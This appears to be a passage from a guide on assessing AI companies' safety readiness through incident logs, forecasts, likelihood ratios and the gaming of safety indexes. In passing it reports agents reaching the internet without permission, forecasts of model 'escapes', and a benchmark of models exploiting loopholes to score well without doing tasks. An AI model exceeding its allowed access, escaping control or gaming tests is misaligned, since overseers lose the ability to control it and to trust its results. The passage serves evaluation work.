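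An assessor should save a dated copy of every important page on the day they read it. The Future of Life Institute did this with the 11 April 2026 model leaderboard it used to choose companies for the Index. The copy should be of the original document where possible, because news reports can contain errors. A news agency story about the Index, carried by NDTV, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the scores put Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

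Each entry needs the date of the event and the date when the public learned of it, so that old incidents don't look like new failures. The table applies this to OpenAI in 2026.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff saw agents reach the internet without permission | Late May | Late August | Newly disclosed: lower the judgement for May, and don't count it as a new failure in August |
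| OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public | 9 July | 9 July | New: check whether the safeguards suit the stronger model |
| OpenAI resumed training after its second pause | 1 October | 23 October | Newly disclosed: correct the length of the pause |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | By mid-October | October | New, but its meaning is unclear |

The dismissals belong in the log even before anyone can interpret them. Zvi complained in *AI #190* that OpenAI hadn't given a good explanation for them.

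When new facts appear, the assessor should add a dated correction rather than edit old entries. In June 2026 someone could reasonably have thought well of OpenAI's testing, because the public didn't know what its staff had seen in May. If the assessor later rewrites that judgement, nobody can tell whether the reasoning was poor or the information was missing.

Readiness can't be observed directly, so it also helps to log forecasts of events that can. An assessor might give a 40% chance that a company will disclose another escape by 30 June 2027. After that date, the assessor squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, which gives 0.36 if the company disclosed one and 0.16 if it didn't. Someone who says 50% every time will average 0.25. An assessor who averages above 0.25 over many forecasts should be less confident in their other judgements too.

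### What would change the verdict

After an incident, assessors can easily find reasons to keep the opinion they already had. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand how each kind of event would affect their verdict. The ratios in this example are also invented.

| Event | Planned response |
|---|---|
| A victim discovers an escape before the company does | Multiply the odds by 0.25 |
| The company finds and publishes an escape that harmed nobody | Leave the odds unchanged |
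| The board's safety committee delays a release and publishes its reasons | Multiply the odds by 2 |
| A new model reaches a higher capability level | Discard the verdict and start again |

The plan also has to allow for both good and bad results. In the earlier example, a good survey result alone would raise confidence from 30% to 37.5%. On the same figures, a bad result has to lower it to about 24%, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 30%. An assessor who would lower their confidence whether staff complain or stay silent has reached a conclusion before seeing the evidence.

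Assessors should report how firm their verdict is, separately from the probability. Suppose an assessor is 30% confident in each of two companies, but has a year of evaluators' reports on one and only a website for the other. One leaked document could easily move the second figure to 10% or 60%. Giving a range for each, such as 25–35% and 10–60%, and naming the most important missing evidence would make the difference clear.

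An F in the Index can reflect either a lack of evidence or evidence of harm. Mistral got an F for governance, where some reviewers found little to evaluate. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Better evidence could change Mistral's grade much more easily than xAI's.

### Comparing each entry with the company's models

Every entry should also record the company's capability level at the time. The most useful measure is the risk level that the company's own framework assigns to its strongest model, even if only staff can use that model. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Falling perplexity is a sign of general progress, but it doesn't show whether a model has become good enough at hacking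 to need stronger safeguards.

The Index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, five weeks later. By the time Anthropic listed in November, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*). If both companies get the same grades in the next edition, they will probably be less ready than before, since their models have improved.

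### When companies improve only what raters score

Companies that know what raters look for may improve those things and nothing else. The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways for companies to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". SaferAI's criteria are even easier to exploit because the study suggests improvements for every score. A company could raise its score from 18%, the median, to 54% by copying the best wording from its competitors' frameworks, without changing any of its safeguards.

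Companies with less at stake may find it easier to write good documents. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, though the five leading companies may simply have something to learn from them.

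Likelihood ratios show how an indicator's value as evidence changes once companies know that assessors use it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assessor is 30% confident in a company and checks whether it has a public whistleblowing policy.

| | Before raters score policies | After raters score policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ready companies with a policy | 60% | 95% |
| Unready companies with a policy | 20% | 85% |
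| Confidence if the company has one | 56% | 32% |
| Confidence if the company has none | 18% | 13% |

Having a policy is strong evidence of readiness when few companies have one, but almost worthless once nearly all of them do. Lacking one then counts against a company more than before, because the company has ignored an easy step that most of its competitors have taken. Raters should therefore keep an indicator that nearly every company has learned to satisfy, but use it to identify the companies that still fail.

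One reply to the objection is that some changes are worth having whatever the motive. Staff can use a whistleblowing channel even if the company created it for a better grade. California can also fine a large developer for breaking a promise in its own safety framework. The promise has to be specific enough to break, which is a good reason for SaferAI to give vague wording lower scores.

Another reply is that raters can make their measures harder to game. The Index's panel does this to some extent, because companies can't know how much weight each reviewer will give each indicator. Raters could also keep a few questions secret until they have collected the evidence, and change those questions every year. If a company improves on the published questions but not on the secret ones, it is probably just trying to raise its score.

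Writing better documents is less likely to improve a company's results on tests of the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 such tests. One measures how often a model exploits loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

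Developers can still train their models to do well on public tests, and a well-behaved model doesn't prove that the company is ready for its next model. Gray Swan says that it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and an OpenAI model came first on this test. That doesn't make the result wrong, but an assessor should check whether another group has repeated the test before giving OpenAI much credit for the result.
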